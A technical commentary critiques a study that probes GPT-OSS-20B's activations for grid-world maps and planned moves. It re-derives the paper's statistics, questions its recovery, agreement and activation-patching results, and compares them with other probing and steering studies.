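Part of the fall in accuracy could come from the probe. The written reasoning differs from run to run, which adds variation to the activations that is unrelated to the board. This would make the map harder to decode with the same amount of training data. The paper also doesn't make clear whether a separate map probe was trained on the later activations. A probe trained only on the earlier activations could lose accuracy because of a simple shift between the two sets, as Martorell's regressions may have done between text formats.

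The next move shows the opposite change. The two-layer plan decoder predicted it correctly in 41.5% of runs before reasoning and 66.5% after. But from *N* = 5 onwards, prefix accuracy was higher before reasoning. In the first version of their paper, Arghal and colleagues reported the same pattern with a four-layer decoder, but the lines crossed earlier:

| Decoder | Next move, before | Next move, after | Longer prefixes easier before reasoning |
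|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers (first version) | 40.3% | 53.9% | By *N* = 4 |
| Two layers (current version) | 41.5% | 66.5% | From *N* = 5 |

The crossing point therefore depends on the probe, so we can't read it as the number of moves the model plans ahead. The scores before reasoning are nearly the same in both versions, but the scores after reasoning differ by 12.6 percentage points. If the underlying runs are the same, the later activations contained a good deal of information about the next move that the four-layer decoder didn't use.

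The crossing also depends on only a few runs. With the four-layer decoder, prefix accuracy fell from 13% before reasoning to 9% after at *N* = 4, and from 6% to 3% at *N* = 5. If the test had 191 runs, as the published percentages suggest, those differences are about eight and six runs.

### Could the crossing come from the decoder?

Suppose that the two-layer decoder predicted the first move after reasoning and then just repeated it. If the agent repeats its previous move with probability *r*, the first five predictions would all be right with probability

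0.665 × r⁴

This is higher than the 7.3% that the decoder scored before reasoning whenever *r* is above about 58%. Even a five-move route with one turn reaches 75%, so 58% isn't a demanding condition. (The calculation leaves out runs with fewer than five moves. If the score counts those as failures, *r* has to be higher.)

If the agent does go straight that often, the activations after reasoning support better five-move predictions than the activations before it, but the trained decoder failed to make them. The crossing would then come from how the decoder learned, not from information fading during reasoning. The same calculation for the four-layer decoder, using 53.9% and 6%, also gives a threshold of 58%.

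Other results don't fit a simple loss of information about the rest of the route either, though the differences are small. The decoder predicted the exact number of moves in 18.9% of runs after reasoning, up from 15.7%, and its median error stayed at one move. The goal-distance probes also had a lower mean error after reasoning, which Arghal and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model has come to represent the distance more accurately.

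### Reorganised, or stored at other tokens?

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model first forms a broad representation of the board, then uses its reasoning to narrow this to what it needs for the next move. This is plausible, since a model that has just decided to move down has little use for the exact position of a distant wall.

The rival explanation follows from attention carrying information only from earlier tokens to later ones. Writing out the reasoning therefore does not change GPT-OSS-20B's activations at the end of the prompt or at the board's cells, and later tokens can still attend to them. The 75% map still exists when the model writes its answer. The comparison shows only that the model did not copy the map equally well to three later tokens.

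Reasoning adds new activations after the old ones, so the word "reorganises" could mislead readers into thinking that reasoning changes a representation that was already there.

The decoder's results on the next move give a good reason to take this explanation seriously. Arghal and colleagues note that the model has usually settled on a move by the end of its reasoning, yet the decoder predicts that move correctly only about two times in three. In most of the remaining runs, the information must be available to the model somewhere, either at other tokens or in a form that the decoder can't use. A low score at these three tokens is therefore weak evidence that a move is unsettled, and a decoded map that is only 60% accurate calls for the same caution.

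The written reasoning may even contain the whole route. If the model writes "down, right, right, up" and then answers "DOWN", the later moves are already in the text, and the model can attend to them at any subsequent token. It would be useful to know how often this happens. If a decoder failed to recover a route the model had just written out, the failure would reflect the limits of the readout position, not of the plan.

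### Choices that are decodable before reasoning

Studies of other kinds of decision help show how much a comparison of two points can miss. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or respond without one. They trained linear probes at nine points, from just before the reasoning starts to the first token after it ends. They measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random case where the model called a tool than to a random case where it didn't. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

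Before any reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.90 on two benchmarks for both main models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark combinations. Scores dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then recovered to nearly 1 by the end. The early predictions matched those at the end of reasoning more than 80% of the time.

GPT-OSS-20B showed the same broad pattern at medium and high reasoning effort, though its early predictions matched the final ones less often. So this model can encode a likely choice before it starts to reason. The 41.5% for grid-world moves is more likely due to the difficulty of the decision than to an inability to encode choices that early. Choosing a tool may only require checking whether one fits the request, while the right move in a maze can depend on walls many steps away.

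But the early probes may be detecting features of the request instead of the model's choice. Esakkiraja and colleagues built one benchmark by combining requests that no available tool could answer with simple requests that a tool could. A probe that detected whether the tools matched the request would score well even if the model's activations did not yet encode a choice.

To test whether the decodable signal affects the model's choice of whether to call a tool, the researchers took the average difference between activations that preceded a tool call and those that didn't, and added it to the model's activations or subtracted it. At the strongest setting, this reversed the choice in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether they added or subtracted the difference. Adding a vector from an unrelated task never reversed the choice. These results show that the signal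 affects the choice, but not that the model had decided before reasoning, because the researchers kept applying the change while the model wrote.

The dip is the most relevant result for the grid world. If Esakkiraja and colleagues had measured only the start and the 5% point, they could have concluded that the model was losing track of its choice, but by the end of the reasoning the choice was easier to decode than at any earlier point. Arghal and colleagues measured the map at only two points, so they can't tell whether it fades steadily, comes and goes, or disappears only when the model switches to formatting its answer.

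### When the model needs its reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five models on four tasks, each with two possible answers. They averaged the activations at the last token before reasoning, separately for cases that ended in "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the averages as a probe. The table compares Logical Deduction, where the model judges whether a conclusion follows from its premises, with Anachronisms, where it judges whether a historical statement contains something from the wrong period. The accuracy columns show the model without and then with reasoning, and AUROC is for the probe before reasoning.

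| Model | Deduction: accuracy | Deduction: AUROC | Anachronisms: accuracy | Anachronisms: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 62.4 / 62.2% | 0.688 | 73.1 / 77.2% | 0.997 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.4 / 89.6% | 0.878 | 87.4 / 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 64.2 / 67.6% | 0.707 | 77.6 / 67.2% | 0.988 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 72.4 / 83.2% | 0.690 | 78.8 / 78.8% | 0.996 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.4 / 88.6% | 0.778 | 75.2 / 87.0% | 1.000 |

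On Anachronisms, the probe could predict the final answer almost perfectly before the models had written anything. On Logical Deduction, where reasoning helped most overall, the probe did much worse. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out those answers while they reason.

This explanation fits the difference between the tasks better than the differences between models. On Logical Deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, about 24 percentage points, but its final answers were the easiest to predict in advance. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its answers were the hardest to predict. A weak model's answers may be hard to decode early because they are partly guesswork, not because the model reasons its way to them.

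An answer that a probe can decode early can still change. Cox and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with a misleading version in cases it had answered correctly. On Anachronisms, this changed more than half of each model's answers. Their term for what the probe decodes, "pre-committed answer", is therefore too strong if it implies that later text makes no difference.

Their results suggest another use for separate scores at each wall density in the grid world. Before reasoning, the next move should be fairly easy to decode on open boards and hard to decode in mazes, and reasoning should raise the score much more for mazes than for open boards. Arghal and colleagues could also make GPT-OSS-20B answer without reasoning. If its moves became much worse, that would support the view that it usually hasn't computed its move by the end of the prompt.

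The comparison is limited because the five models aren't trained to reason at length the way GPT-OSS-20B is. Cox and colleagues also tested one reasoning model. They had some success decoding its answers early, but little success changing them by adding the probe's direction to its activations.

### A decision that appears only at the end

The closest parallel to the grid-world result comes from group conversations. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, gave Qwen3-8B the start of a conversation and asked it either to speak or to stay silent. They trained linear probes to predict its decision and compared them with a baseline that used only the text of the conversation:

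| Version of Qwen3-8B | Point | Probe AUROC | Text baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with reasoning | Before reasoning | 0.664 | 0.631 |
| Original model, with reasoning | After reasoning | 0.976 | Not given |
| Fine-tuned to decide without reasoning | End of prompt | 0.997 | 0.621 |

Before reasoning, the probe's score of 0.664 barely beat the text baseline, so there was little sign of a decision. Without that baseline, the score might have looked like modest evidence of one. The fine-tuned version has to answer at the end of the prompt, and its decision can be decoded almost perfectly there, whereas a model that reasons first doesn't need to have decided by that point.

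Mendi and Bent also decoded what kind of help each conversation needed, such as correcting a factual error or defining a concept. This was easiest before reasoning and became harder as the reasoning went on, while the decision became easy to decode only near the end. Similarly, in GPT-OSS-20B, information about the situation becomes harder to decode and information about the action becomes easier. Finding a similar shift in another model and task makes it less likely that the grid-world result is an oddity of one probe.

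It's unclear what the shift means. Mendi and Bent suggest that the model first identifies what the conversation needs and then decides whether to speak, which resembles Arghal and colleagues' account. But in the conversation task too, the model could still look up the earlier information at later tokens, even though the probe no longer detects it.

Mendi and Bent also warn that a probe at the end of the reasoning may recover the text the model has just written. In the grid world, some of the rise to 66.5% could therefore come from the phrase "so go down". The activations would then contain the decision, but the probe would provide no evidence about whether the model made it before writing those words.

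### The chosen move and the next word

A probe may also pick up a word that the model is about to write. This matters when the reasoning compares several options, because the next option mentioned is often not the final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) separates the two by training probes of the same design on the same activations, one to predict the next option mentioned and one to predict the final answer.

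In their main test, Han and colleagues had Qwen3.5-4B solve artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. They took the activation at the token just before the model named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. The probe predicting which candidate the model would name next was correct 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% for guessing among the wrong candidates. The probe predicting the final answer was correct only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result, with 86.7% for the next candidate and 24.0% for the final answer.

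They also measured how easily the final answer could be decoded around the point where Qwen3.5-4B first wrote it in its conclusion:

| Position | Final answer decoded correctly |
|---|---|
| 16 tokens before | 18.2% |
| 4 tokens before | 39.3% |
| 1 token before | 85.7% |
| 2 tokens after | 38.9% |

By this measure, an answer can go from nearly undetectable to obvious within a few words, then become hard to decode again right after the model writes it. In the grid world, the readout after reasoning comes a few tokens before the model names its move in the JSON object, and possibly just after it has named the move in its reasoning. A next-move accuracy of 66.5% would be unsurprising there even if the move were already determined. The accuracy might be much higher at the token immediately before "DOWN".

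When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions with reasoning switched on, the model's final answer was easier to decode than the next option its reasoning would mention. At one of the two layers they tested, the probe for the final answer was 62.8 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common letter, compared with 23.0 points for the next mention. The final answer was already decodable to some extent before the reasoning had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5%, so it was decoding the model's choice rather than the correct answer.

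It is unclear why the order reversed, because the model, the task, the positions and the probe all changed together. The change of probe is directly relevant to the grid world, though. The probe in the second test could use every token up to the one in question, whereas the earlier probe had to use a single activation. If an answer is spread over several tokens, a probe that uses all of them can find it, but one limited to a single activation may not.

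Han and colleagues also tried the more flexible probe on the artificial puzzles, but their probes for the next mention did not train reliably. Because the simpler probe had decoded the next mention almost perfectly in the main test, they treat the failure as a problem with the probe or its training, not as evidence that the information was absent.

Their approach would be easy to adapt to GPT-OSS-20B. Researchers could train one probe to predict the next direction word in the reasoning and another to predict the chosen move, then compare the probes at tokens where that word and the move differ. They should also score a rule that takes the last direction word in the reasoning as the model's move. If the rule were right 95% of the time, a decoder that scored 66.5% after reasoning would be less accurate than the rule, which uses only the text.

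### Probing the whole reasoning

Deciding between the two explanations requires measurements at many more tokens. This need not be expensive, because one pass over a saved prompt and its reasoning gives the activation at every token. Researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Take activations at the cells of the board, at both sets of template tokens, at regular intervals through the reasoning, and just before the model writes its move.
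2. At each point, train separate probes for the agent's position, the goal's position, the walls, the next move and the moves after it. Use the same number of runs for every point and repeat the training several times, so that chance differences between probes don't look like changes in the model.
3. Line the runs up by the first mention of the chosen move as well as by the share of the reasoning completed. Otherwise, an abrupt change that occurs at different times in different runs would look gradual on average.
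4. Compare the probes after the prompt with baselines that use only the words written so far.

The activations at the board's cell tokens don't change during reasoning, so they need to be measured only once. At the agent's token, the interesting target is the agent's row and column rather than its label. If the map can be decoded more accurately at tokens near the end of the board than at the template tokens, then later reasoning can draw on a better map than any that Arghal and colleagues decoded.

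Different patterns would support different conclusions:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The map is hard to decode at every token late in the reasoning | The model stops carrying the map forward, though it can still look up the board |
| The map is clear where the model compares routes, but not at the template tokens | The fall to 60% reflects where the researchers took the activations |
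| The chosen move is decodable well before the reasoning mentions it | The model has at least a strong leaning before it writes |
| The chosen move is decodable only around its mentions | The model decides as it writes, or the probe is picking up the words |

Researchers could separate the two possibilities in the last row by looking at runs in which the last direction the model names differs from the one it chooses. A probe that predicts the chosen direction in those runs must be using more than the most recent direction word.

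## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can decode a map from GPT-OSS-20B's activations even if the model chooses its moves without using that information. Arghal and colleagues looked for a link between the decoded map and the model's moves by checking whether the moves would be good on that map, and by replacing activations to see whether the moves changed.

### Scoring moves on the decoded map

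The comparison works as follows:

1. Before each move, decode a map from the layer 15 activations taken before reasoning, using the MLP probe trained on all board sizes.
2. Put the agent in the cell with the highest probability of being the agent, and do the same for the goal. This removes the surplus marks.
3. Compute the optimal policy on this map.
4. Check whether the model's move is optimal on the decoded map and, separately, whether it is optimal on the true board.

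The decoded map from the first section lacked the wall between the agent and the goal, so "right" would be the correct answer on that map, while "down" would be the correct answer on the true board.

The recovery rate is the share of moves wrong on the true board that are right on the decoded map.

| Board size | 7×7 | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal on the true board | 97.3% | 95.2% | 84.1% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
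| Optimal on the decoded map | 90.1% | 88.2% | 77.3% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Recovery rate | 48.3% | 42.4% | 74.2% | 64.5% | 60.1% |

| Wall density | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal on the true board | 100.0% | 94.5% | 88.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% | 66.6% |
| Optimal on the decoded map | 94.6% | 89.1% | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.4% | 65.8% |
| Recovery rate | No errors | 88.4% | 82.4% | 49.6% | 47.8% | 37.4% |

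On average, 82.5% of the model's moves are optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model's actions are broadly consistent with its internal representation of the board.

But any agent that navigates well will score well on any map that resembles the true board. On boards without interior walls, GPT-OSS-20B never made a wrong move, and 94.6% of its moves were also optimal on the decoded map. An agent that made the same moves without having a map would get the same score. The natural baseline is A*'s score on the decoded maps. A* works from the true board and has no access to the model's activations, so if it also scored around 82%, the model's score would not be evidence of what the model uses.

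The score can also be high when the probe's map is very inaccurate. On 15×15 boards, the probe usually puts the agent and the goal in the wrong cells and mislabels nearly a third of the board. Yet 78.5% of moves are optimal on the probe's maps, almost the same share as on the true boards, because very different maps can have the same best first move.

If the model were acting on the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better than the true board wherever the two call for different moves. The published figures are enough to estimate whether they do. Let *T* be the share of moves that are optimal on the true board, *D* the share that are optimal on the decoded map, and *R* the recovery rate. Then

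optimal on the decoded map only = (1 − T) × R

optimal on both = D − (1 − T) × R

For 15×15 boards, the first is 0.213 × 0.601, or 12.8%, and the second is 78.5% − 12.8%, or 65.7%. The rest follows by subtraction:

| Board size | Optimal on both | True board only | Decoded map only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 88.8% | 8.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| 9×9 | 86.2% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 11×11 | 65.5% | 18.6% | 11.8% | 4.1% |
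| 13×13 | 65.2% | 14.2% | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| 15×15 | 65.7% | 13.0% | 12.8% | 8.5% |

The true board predicts the moves far better than the decoded map does on small boards and about as well on the largest. The decoded map isn't the better predictor at any board size, and it is better at only one wall density, 0.4, where it fits 90.0% of moves and the true board fits 88.9%.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the decoded map scores lower because reducing the agent and the goal to single cells discards the uncertainty in the activations. That may be part of the reason, but the model may also have better information about the board than the probe recovers, since it can attend to the cells in the prompt throughout its reasoning.

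They also report the inverse of recovery, which is the share of moves wrong on the decoded map that are right on the true board. It falls from 86.6% on 7×7 boards to 61.1% on 15×15 boards. The estimates in the table imply 86% and 60%, so they fit the published figures well. (The same calculation gives 39% for boards at density 1, where the paper reports 60.9%. The published figures are averages over groups of boards with very different error rates, which may explain the mismatch.)

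Arghal and colleagues interpret the fall as growing uncertainty in the model's representation of the board. However, inverse recovery also tends to fall when the model makes more mistakes, because fewer of its moves are right on the true board. At density 0, inverse recovery must be 100% because every move there is right.

### What recovery can show

The recovery rate averages 57.9% over the five board sizes. Arghal and colleagues infer that a substantial fraction of failures come from an inaccurate picture of the board rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This would be an important result because the moves alone could not distinguish between these two explanations.

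The average weights each board size equally, although the model makes few mistakes on the small boards. Averaging over the densities instead gives 61.1%. Weighting the densities by their error rates lowers this to about 51%, because the mazes at density 1 have the most errors and the lowest recovery.

A wrong map will also make many errors look correct by chance. Imagine a map with no connection to the true board, with an open interior of *m* × *m* cells and the agent and goal in random places. A given move, such as up, is optimal on this map whenever the goal is in a higher row than the agent. The probability of that is

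P = m / (2(m + 1))

An unrelated open map would give a recovery rate of 42% by chance on a 7×7 board, which has a 5×5 interior, and 46% on a 15×15 board. Actual recovery is 48.3% on 7×7 boards and 42.4% on 9×9 boards, close to this chance rate. Walls lower the chance rate because they leave fewer ties between moves. If exactly one of the four moves were optimal and all directions were equally likely, the chance rate would be 25%.

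Recovery of 60% to 74% on the larger boards is well above these rates, but the model's errors are not random. Suppose the model tends to move straight toward the goal, and sometimes does so even when a wall makes a detour necessary. The probe often labels walls as open, and if it mislabels that wall, the direct move is optimal on the decoded map. The error then counts as recovered even if the probe missed the wall for reasons unrelated to the model's mistake. This could explain why recovery is highest at density 0.2, where the only obstacles to a direct route are a few scattered walls.

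Three baselines would help separate these explanations:

| Map used to score the wrong moves | What it measures |
|---|---|
| A map decoded from another board of the same size and density | Recovery by chance |
| The true board with all its interior walls removed | Errors that come from heading straight for the goal |
| The true board with the probe's labelling errors from another board | Recovery from a map that is equally inaccurate, but in unrelated places |

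The last one is the most demanding. If the real decoded maps accounted for many more of the model's errors than these maps did, the probe and the model would be making errors in the same places. That would be good evidence that the probe reads something connected to the model's choices.

Arghal and colleagues write that faulty representations explain failures particularly on low-density boards and on small to medium boards. Their results support the claim about density, but recovery is lowest on the two smallest board sizes.

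### Allowing several positions

The probe locates the agent and the goal only approximately, so a move may be sensible for a position close to the most probable one. Arghal and colleagues therefore also score moves against the 3, 5 or 10 most probable positions. In the first version of their paper, they decided against testing all combinations of marked cells, calling that "a rather loose evaluation".

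Ten candidate positions each for the agent and the goal make up to 100 pairs, and a move can count as correct if it is optimal for any one of them. Suppose the agent is in column 3 of an open row and the goal is in column 5, so that only right is optimal. If the agent's candidates include column 5 and the goal's include column 4, left is optimal for that pair and can also count as correct. When the agent is near the goal, the two sets of candidates can overlap so much that every direction is optimal for some pair.

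Scores must rise as the number of candidates grows, whether or not the model uses the map. To interpret the rise, researchers need to know how many of the four moves each test accepts. If the ten-candidate test accepted three moves on average, an agent moving at random would score 75%.

### An agreement score that is too high

Arghal and colleagues also measure "agreement", the share of actions that are optimal on both the true board and the decoded map, and report an average of 84%. Agreement can't be higher than the share of actions optimal on the true board or the share optimal on the decoded map, but the reported agreement is higher than at least one of these in nine of the eleven groups. It is higher than both on 13×13 boards and at density 0.4. At density 0, every action is optimal on the true board, so agreement should equal the 94.6% of actions that are optimal on the decoded map,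 but the paper reports 98.6%.

The column may measure something else, such as how often the two optimal policies share a move, regardless of what the model did. The README for Arghal and colleagues' code lists no command for computing agreement, but they released the test runs and the probe's predictions, so anyone can recalculate it. Until someone does, the column is best not used as evidence. The estimates above would put agreement at about 74% under the stated definition.

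### Replacing activations

Comparing the model's moves with the maps decoded by the probe can only show that the two are correlated. Activation patching is a more direct test. Researchers run the model on two boards, then run it on the first board again while replacing some of its activations with those from the second. If the model now makes the move that suits the second board, the replaced activations influence its choice.

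Arghal and colleagues paired each 7×7 board with a copy in which they had moved either the agent or the goal. They kept only pairs that had no optimal move in common and for which the model, without patching, chose an optimal move on both boards. For example, with the agent at (3,3) on an open board, moving the goal from (3,5) to (3,1) changes the optimal move from right to left. They patched in both directions between the two boards.

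They patched four sets of tokens: the whole written grid, only the cells that differ between the boards, the template tokens before reasoning, and the template tokens after reasoning. Their probes used activations from the template tokens. For each set, they patched layers 7, 15 and 23 separately, then all layers at once.

| Patch | Result |
|---|---|
| One layer at a time | The move changed in 0 of 456 runs |
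| All layers at once | The move changed every time, according to the appendix |
| Control pairs, where the move should stay the same | The move stayed the same in 144 of 144 runs |

The 456 runs probably come from far fewer boards. Four sites, three layers and two directions make 24 combinations, and 456 is 24 × 19. If there were 19 independent pairs, a patch that works on up to about 15% of pairs could still have failed on all 19.

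The control is useful only if it includes patches to all layers, because it would then show that such a large intervention doesn't damage the model's ability to answer. If the 144 runs patched one layer at a time, their stability adds nothing, since single-layer patches didn't change any moves in the main experiment either.

### Why patching every layer works

Patching all layers at the grid's tokens is nearly the same as giving the model the other board. The instructions before the grid are identical for both boards, and only the template tokens come between the grid and the model's reasoning. Once every grid token has the other board's activations at every layer, the model computes everything that follows from the other board. (Only the first layer's attention can still read the original symbols, if the researchers leave the input vectors unpatched.)

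The same is true when they patch only the cells that differ. The prompts differ only in those cells, so replacing their activations at every layer gives the other tokens the activations they would have had for the other board. The model had already chosen the right move on both boards, so the move has to change. This is a good check of the patching code, but it doesn't show where the model stores its map.

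The template tokens are a different matter:

| Patched tokens | What still encodes the original board after a patch to all layers |
|---|---|
| Whole grid | Almost nothing |
| Cells that differ | Almost nothing |
| Template tokens before reasoning | Every cell of the grid |
| Template tokens after reasoning | Every cell of the grid and the written reasoning |

If patching three template tokens changed the move every time, even though the model could still look up the original board, that would be the best evidence so far that the model relies on the information stored in those tokens. The paper is inconsistent on this point. In the appendix, Arghal and colleagues write that patching all layers was "always effective", without giving the number of runs, but the main text limits the effect to certain tokens. The narrower claim is safer. An effect at the grid tokens follows from how a transformer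 works, but an effect at the template tokens would need its own results, with a count for each site.

### Why patching one layer fails

The most direct test of the decoded map is to patch layer 15 at the template tokens before reasoning, using activations from a run on another board. The probe would then decode that other board, but the model's move never changed. The map the probe reads at this point is therefore not enough to determine the move, at least on these boards.

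Arghal and colleagues suggest that the information is distributed across layers, so replacing one layer leaves the rest in place. A simpler explanation for the null result at the template tokens is that the model reads the board again while it reasons. The null result after reasoning is even less surprising, because if the reasoning ends with "so go right", the model can copy the direction from there, whatever the patched tokens encode. How the patched runs handled the reasoning also matters for the template tokens. A model that writes new reasoning after the patch could act on the changed activations, but one given its old reasoning can just follow the text.

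The results for the whole grid are harder to explain by distribution across layers. If a patch replaces the residual stream at layer 7 for every grid token, the later layers at those tokens build on the replaced vectors, so they also match the other board. Patching layer 7 is then equivalent to patching layers 7 to 24, and differs from patching all layers only in layers 1 to 6. Since the layer 7 patch never changed the move and the patch of all layers always did, the model would have to take the contents of the cells mainly from those early layers.

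This would be a surprisingly specific result, and the method may explain it instead. If the patch replaced only what layer 7 adds to the residual stream, the other layers' contributions would remain and the patch would be much weaker. Researchers could settle this by replacing the residual stream over the whole grid at one layer at a time, starting at layer 1. Patching at layer 1 should change the move, because it is almost the same as patching every layer, and repeating the test at later layers would show where the effect disappears.

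Patching can also miss an effect because the activation has several copies of the information. A better test of the template tokens would stop the reasoning tokens from attending to the grid, so that the model had to rely on information already in its activations by the end of the prompt. If it could still navigate, and patching the template tokens then changed its moves, the map in those tokens would be usable even though the model doesn't normally need it.

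### Weak steering in strategic games

Work on games with hidden information shows the same gap between reading and changing a model's behaviour. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B to predict facts the model had to infer, such as an opponent's strategy or hidden card. They then added the probe's weights to the model's activations to push it towards a different belief, and checked whether its actions moved closer to those it would take if that belief were true.

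In games where two players repeatedly choose between two actions, steering worked in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For GPT-OSS-20B in a version of Kuhn Poker, a simple card game, it worked about half the time, no better than chance. However, the poker test is demanding because Sobotka and colleagues compared the steered model with one facing an opponent who really had a better card and bet accordingly, so the target reflected a change in the betting as well as in the belief.

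The weak effect in the repeated games is more informative than the null result in the grid world in one respect. The prompt told the model to answer with only a single letter, so it had no written reasoning in which to look up the facts again. But adding a probe's weights changes only one direction in the activation, whereas patching replaces the entire vector, and this makes the weak effect less informative.

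Sobotka and colleagues also had a counterpart to the comparison with the decoded map. In the repeated games, they computed the action with the highest expected payoff under the decoded belief:

a* = argmax<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>a′</sub> b(a′) u(a, a′)

Here *b*(*a*′) is the decoded probability that the opponent plays *a*′, and *u*(*a*, *a*′) is the model's payoff. This rule did better than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the models contain accurate information but fail to act on it.

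That conclusion is too strong, because many of the games can be played well without any belief about the opponent. In the printed example prompt, action B yields 9.6 or 7.9 and action A only 4.2 or 4.4, so B is better whatever the opponent does. With payoffs drawn independently at random, one action is better against both of the opponent's actions in half of all games. In those games the rule picks the best action even if the decoded belief is wrong. The models also tended to favour the letter A, which lowers their payoffs for reasons unrelated to beliefs. The comparison would be much more informative if it were restricted to games where the best action depends on what the opponent does.

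The equivalent for the grid world would be to run A* on the decoded maps and carry out its moves on the true boards. If A* reached the goal more often than GPT-OSS-20B, the activations would contain useful information about the board that the model wasn't using. The decoded maps get many walls wrong, so A* might well do worse.

### Edits that do change behaviour

Editing a single layer can have a large effect. Besides the maze transformers and the Sokoban agent, where edits to decoded maps and plans changed behaviour, there is an example from language models playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, averaged activations for messages that stressed mutual benefit and for messages that put the sender first, and took the difference between the averages as a direction. They then removed this direction from the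 activations at one layer each time the model chose an action:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

At layer 22 of Qwen 2.5 7B, this edit raised the share of rounds in which the model switched actions from 6% to 70%. The model remained confident in each choice, so the edit didn't just make it act at random. But Lorè and colleagues didn't test removing random directions, so some of the effect could come from the disturbance itself. Each changed action also becomes part of the history for later rounds, which can amplify a small initial effect.

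In both 28-layer models that Lorè and colleagues tested, removing the direction had no clear effect up to layer 18 but worked at layers 20, 22 and 24. The same relative depths in GPT-OSS-20B, which has 24 layers, would be about layers 17 to 21. Arghal and colleagues patched layers 7, 15 and 23 in their grid-world experiments, so they may have missed the layers where a choice of action is easiest to change. They also patched at template tokens, while Lorè and colleagues edited the token from which the model produced its action. Patching GPT-OSS-20B at layers 17 to 21, just before it writes "DOWN", would be closer to what Lorè and colleagues did.

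A probe can also be useful without being used to make the edits. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to extract what a language model has inferred about its user, for instance that the user is paranoid. They report that the decoder predicts how the model behaves after targeted edits to its internals. This is a higher standard than accuracy on ordinary inputs, because if a decoder picked up leftover information that the model no longer used, there would be no reason to expect it to predict correctly after an edit changed the model's behaviour.

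Researchers could hold the grid-world probe to the same standard by patching the goal's position at the grid tokens, starting at different layers, and recording both the map the probe decodes at the end of the prompt and the model's move. If the decoded goal and the move switched to the new board at the same layers, the probe would be tracking information that matters for the choice of move. If the decoded goal changed but the model still headed for the old goal, the model would be getting the goal's position from somewhere else.
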